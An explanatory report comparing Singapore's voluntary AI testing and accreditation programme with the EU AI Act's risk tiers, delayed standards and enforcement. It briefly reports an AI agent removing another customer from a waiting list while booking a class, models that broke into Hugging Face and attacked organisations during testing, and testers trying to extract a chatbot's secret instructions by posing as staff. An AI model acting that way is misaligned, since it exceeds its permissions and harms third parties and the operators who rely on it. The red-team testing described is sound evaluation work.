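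The sandbox has grown slowly. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) gives a total of 30 applications, which appears to include the 17 from the pilot, since the Foundation presented only 13 new cases that May. But the new cases are more varied, and include an agent that helps with hiring, a legal research tool and a chatbot that gives emotional support to children.

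Under Ng, IMDA released its guide to testing language-model applications in January 2026. The guide began as a draft during the pilot, which covered made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. A similar guide for AI agents followed on 14 October. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that Ng introduced it with recent examples of agents going wrong, including one that was supposed to book a gym class in Australia and removed another customer from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent got the booking would have called that a success. In the guide, IMDA therefore asks companies to check the tools an agent used, the data it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions.

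Ng also named the first five firms accredited as AI testers: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had taken part in the pilot. The Foundation checks their technical skills, track record, finances and capacity, charges no fee, and requires them to renew after 12 months. Ng said accreditation covers particular kinds of test and does not mean a firm can test every AI system, according to AsiaOne.

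Accreditation should help a hospital or bank that can't tell a good tester from a bad one. It does less to address the tester's incentives, because the company being tested chooses the tester and usually pays at least part of the bill. Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said accreditation would let firms prove their independence, but the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* doesn't list independence from the client among its criteria.

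The programme also relies on large technology companies. In June 2026, IMDA and Microsoft announced a partnership on AI safety because, they said, AI is moving faster than any single organisation can manage (CNA, *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*, 2026). IMDA also consulted Microsoft, Google and Amazon, among other companies, on its guide to testing agents. These companies know a great deal about how agents fail, but they also sell AI products.

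### Are the tested systems safer?

The best public evidence comes from a sandbox case in which the tester, Knovel, retested the system after repairs. Nanyang Technological University's medical school uses a voice chatbot that plays a patient so students can practise taking a medical history. Knovel asked it the same 29 questions in warm, neutral and curt tones, in English and Chinese. It also tried to trick the chatbot, for instance by saying the simulation was over or by posing as quality-assurance staff who needed to see its secret instructions.

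After the school made changes, Knovel tested the chatbot again. It had become better at resisting tricks, but the updates had made it less stable in handling the two languages, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*. So testing did lead to a safer system in one respect, and a second round caught a fault that the repairs had caused. The case study doesn't give failure rates before and after the changes, so it is hard to say how large either effect was.

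The results are also hard to generalise because the companies volunteered. A firm that applies to have its chatbot tested and agrees to publish a case study is probably more careful than average. Firms that suspect their products are unsafe have good reason not to apply, so the programme could work well for every participant and still miss the systems most likely to hurt people.

The pilot's findings do not include an estimate of the harm that testing prevented. That would require comparing tested and untested systems, for example by how many serious errors reached patients or customers. Such a comparison is difficult when serious errors are rare and companies have no general duty to report them. The Foundation could start more simply by collecting error rates from before and after testing and publishing them without company names.

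The Foundation replies that the pilot's purpose was to learn how companies choose and carry out tests, and to help a market for testing services grow. Some participants worried about revealing how their tests or applications worked, so demanding results might have kept them away. The Foundation also states that accreditation does not guarantee safety or cover changes made after a test, and that companies remain responsible for the risks they accept.

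This is a fair defence of the pilot, and the Foundation deserves credit for being open about the limits. It is less convincing for a permanent programme meant to build public trust, because a patient at Changi General Hospital can read how SoftServe tested the summaries but not how often they were wrong.

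## How does this approach compare with the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act will require companies to test high-risk AI systems and document the results before selling them. Singapore lets each company decide whether to do this. As of December 2026, the EU requirements are still a year from taking effect, partly because the technical standards that support them are late. The rules already in force cover banned uses, disclosure and general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

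### What Lew said about Europe

Lew compared Singapore's approach with the EU's in July 2023, when the Act was still a draft. He said the EU was "looking to introduce a new AI Act", while Japan and the UK had issued or were preparing guidance instead of "hard regulations". Singapore had chosen "a balanced approach", he said, to serve both data protection and innovation. He did not criticise the Act. Regulators everywhere call their own approach balanced, so his use of the word is only weak evidence that he thought Europe leaned too far towards control.

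In the same passage, Lew mentioned that Italy's data protection authority had banned ChatGPT. He listed its reasons, including that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data and set no age limits, but did not say whether he agreed. He dated the ban to May, but the authority ordered it at the end of March and lifted it about a month later, after OpenAI made changes.

Italy acted under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, and did not need an AI law. PDPC, which Lew led, enforces a similar kind of law, so the Italian case supports Singapore's view that existing law can deal with AI. The case also shows a regulator using such a law much more forcefully than Lew said he wanted to.

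### What the Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide. The high-risk level includes software that scores exams, decides who gets a loan or sorts CVs. At the next level down, companies must label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act adds no new duties for most other systems, such as spam filters.

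The developer of a high-risk system must assess its risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Before sale, it must also complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements. An outside body carries out the assessment for some products, including many medical devices. The developer of hiring software assesses its own product, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

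The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build into their products. Developers of these models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaking the rules on high-risk systems or general-purpose models. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of the two.

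### A law waiting for its standards

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

- 2 February 2025: the first eight bans took effect.
- 2 August 2025: duties for general-purpose models began.
- 2 August 2026: disclosure rules began, and the authorities could start enforcing the rules already in effect.
- 2 December 2026: a ninth ban took effect, on AI that generates sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material.
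- 2 December 2027: duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software.
- 2 August 2028: duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys or medical devices.

Stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to comply by 2 August 2026. An amending law that postponed this date came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

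The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one that August. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated by its research service). A company that follows one of these "harmonised" standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without one, the company has to work out for itself what the Act means by, for example, suitable accuracy.

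This is the best evidence for the view IMDA put forward in 2023 that technical tools and standards have to be ready before regulation can work. The European Commission came close to the same view when it called standards voluntary "but decisive for legal certainty", because companies learn from them what to do and authorities learn what to check. But the quality management standard was also late, though it needs no breakthrough in AI testing. That weakens the evidence, because slow committees may have caused the delays as much as immature science did.

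The standards bodies have tried to work faster. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced "an exceptional and temporary measure" allowing a draft to skip the final formal vote if its consultation went well. A year later, the process drew a complaint about openness, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports the request that followed. Singapore's testing programme has a similar problem because technology companies help write the tests.

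The delay also leaves the substance of the law largely unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". If Raposo is right, companies will have much the same difficulty meeting its requirements in December 2027.

### Enforcement without standards

The EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models without standards in place. The Commission has not requested any, and instead points developers to a code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of compliance that standards would. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and, according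 to The Next Web, fine a company just for refusing to hand over information.

The Act's first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. During testing in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

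The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far. So even a law with 113 articles may not cover a serious failure like this. The Commission can at least demand answers while the legal question is unsettled.

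Staffing may limit how much the EU AI Office does with these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030.

### What binds companies in Singapore

A company in Singapore has no general duty to test its AI, but it must obey other laws when using it. In July 2026, MDDI (2026) used this point to answer Alex Yeo, an MP who had asked when a high-risk use of AI would warrant regulation. The ministry gave three examples: employers who use AI must follow the "upcoming" Workplace Fairness Act; the police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act to disrupt AI-enabled scams; and a 2024 amendment to election law covers deepfakes of candidates. The data protection law and the online safety code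 from Lew's time also apply.

The ministry promised "timely implementation" of new measures if existing ones prove inadequate and it can design a suitable response. It also said that guidelines for banks and hospitals "may not be for compliance at the outset", but give regulators feedback for future policy. Lew's colleague Lee Wan Sie had applied the same idea of guidelines as practice for regulation to AI Verify three years earlier.

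On 20 July 2026, PDPC issued advisory guidelines on how the data protection law applies to generative AI, which Baker McKenzie (2026) explains. Suppose a shopping app wants to train a large model on its customers' messages and needs their consent. A line in the privacy policy about "new product development" is no longer enough. The app has to explain which data it will use, how it will use them in training and what the model is for. It may not need consent if an exception in the law applies, such as the one for business improvement, so the new notice requirement applies less widely than some press coverage suggested.

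The chatbot label that IMDA launched the same day is voluntary. IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* propose an "info card" that tells users what the chatbot can do, how safe and reliable it is, what happens to their data and how to report a problem. Each part needs at least one concrete statement, so a general assurance such as "we take safety seriously" is not enough. IMDA considers universal safety thresholds impractical because risks vary widely, so it wants companies to publish their own commitments and let the public judge them.

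The card asks for more information than the EU's basic duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. But the EU duty applies to every company that offers a chatbot in the EU, unless it is obvious that the chatbot is a machine. GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?* lists Google's Gemini app, Singapore Airlines and the banks DBS and OCBC among the card's early supporters. These companies have valuable reputations. The guidelines name Character.AI and Replika as examples of companion chatbots, where the risks include addiction and self-harm. A parent worried about those risks would probably want cards from these two first, but neither appears in GovInsider's list, which gives only examples.

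### Screening job applicants

Suppose a retailer in Spain and another in Singapore buy the same software to rank job applicants. The software was trained on past hiring decisions and gives people over 50 lower scores. The table compares what the law requires of a private company in Spain, once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, with what it requires in Singapore.

| | EU, from 2 December 2027 | Singapore |
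|---|---|---|
| Before use | The developer assesses risks; the retailer assigns trained staff to oversee the software and tells applicants about it | No AI-specific duty; data protection law covers applicants' details |
| Tests | The developer must test accuracy and check its data for bias | Voluntary, for example with AI Verify or an outside tester |
| Proof | Technical records, a signed declaration and a CE mark | Any report the companies choose to produce |
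| Rejected applicant | Can complain to an authority and ask the retailer to explain the software's role | Can complain about misuse of data and, once the new law starts, bring a discrimination claim |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act | S$1 million, or 10% of Singapore turnover for larger firms, under data protection law |

The main difference is that in Europe the evidence should exist before anyone complains. A Spanish official who suspects age bias can ask for the developer's records and see what it checked. In Singapore, a rejected 55-year-old applicant may never learn that software ranked her. Data protection law gives her limited help, because employers can withhold opinions kept only to judge candidates, and these may include a score. The Workplace Fairness Act will ban age discrimination, but she has to suspect it before she can complain. Until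 the Act takes effect, she can complain under Singapore's fair employment guidelines, and the manpower ministry can restrict an offending employer's right to hire foreign workers.

Yeo had also asked whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight when software alone makes employment decisions. In reply, MDDI cited the Workplace Fairness Act, which covers whether the outcome is fair, and made no commitment on oversight.

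The AI Act offers less protection in hiring than the table suggests. Developers assess their own compliance, so hiring software can reach the market without outside testing. In Singapore's voluntary programme, by contrast, an outside specialist tested an agent that helps with hiring. The Act also doesn't provide compensation for job applicants, who would have to seek it under discrimination or data protection law, much as they would in Singapore.

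The transition period is a bigger weakness. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk duties will apply to software put on the EU market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The Spanish retailer could therefore use software launched in November 2027 for years without those duties applying. For now, its applicants, like those in Singapore, rely on general laws, though the GDPR protects them more than Singapore's law does because it restricts fully automated decisions.

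### If nobody has to test

Voluntary testing tends to miss the companies with the most to hide. A developer that suspects its hiring software is biased may even be safer not testing it, because a bad result could become evidence in a discrimination claim. The new law could change this if employers start asking developers for test results to protect themselves, but a small employer is unlikely to know what to ask for.

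Singapore responds that existing law covers the harm and that Parliament can act quickly when it doesn't. The election deepfake law, which took about five weeks to pass, supports this. Europe has been slower. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under another digital law in January 2026, after sexual deepfakes made with its Grok tool appeared there. The AI Act's ban on software that makes such images took effect about ten months later.

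But a fake video of a politician or a nude image of a schoolgirl is easy to notice, while a hiring tool that lowers older people's scores could go unnoticed for years. Parliament's ability to act quickly doesn't help if nobody knows there is a problem. A duty to test is most useful for hidden harms like this, and it could be narrow. Singapore could require a bias check for hiring software and leave other AI alone, and AI Verify can already compare a model's errors across groups.

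The delay in the European standards does not rule out a duty to run a test, keep the result and show it to a regulator on request, because such a duty depends much less on the state of the science than a required level of performance does.

### Can a small market set terms?

Singapore has about 6 million people and the EU about 450 million, so a developer would give up a much larger market by leaving the EU. The EU can also impose larger fines. It could fine a developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion up to €600 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. If €200 million of those sales came from Singapore, Singapore's data protection fine, capped at 10% of local turnover, would be at most €20 million.

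Still, a small market can impose some rules on foreign companies. The online safety code that took effect under Lew binds foreign platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and they have stayed in Singapore. A modest testing requirement would probably not drive out developers either, especially if they could reuse evidence prepared for Europe. A requirement to redesign a model just for Singapore would be much harder to enforce.

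Singapore may also benefit from European enforcement without passing its own law. If the Commission forces a developer to make a model safer and the developer sells the same version everywhere, users in Singapore get the safer model too. But they have no right to it, and the developer could sell the safer version only in Europe. The Commission also might not look for the faults that matter most in Singapore, such as safeguards that fail in Malay or Tamil.

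In the Issues in Science and Technology article, Manoj Harjani says it is unclear whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines are enough for the riskier uses of AI. At Davos in 2025, a television journalist asked whether Singapore was "pretty relaxed" about regulation, and Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, defended a "very light touch" that leaves room to adapt. Harjani doubts that the country can stay relaxed as other governments' rules develop. He also worries that AI could cause upheaval that existing policies can't address, and a country of 6 million would struggle to manage such upheaval alone even if it had an AI Act.
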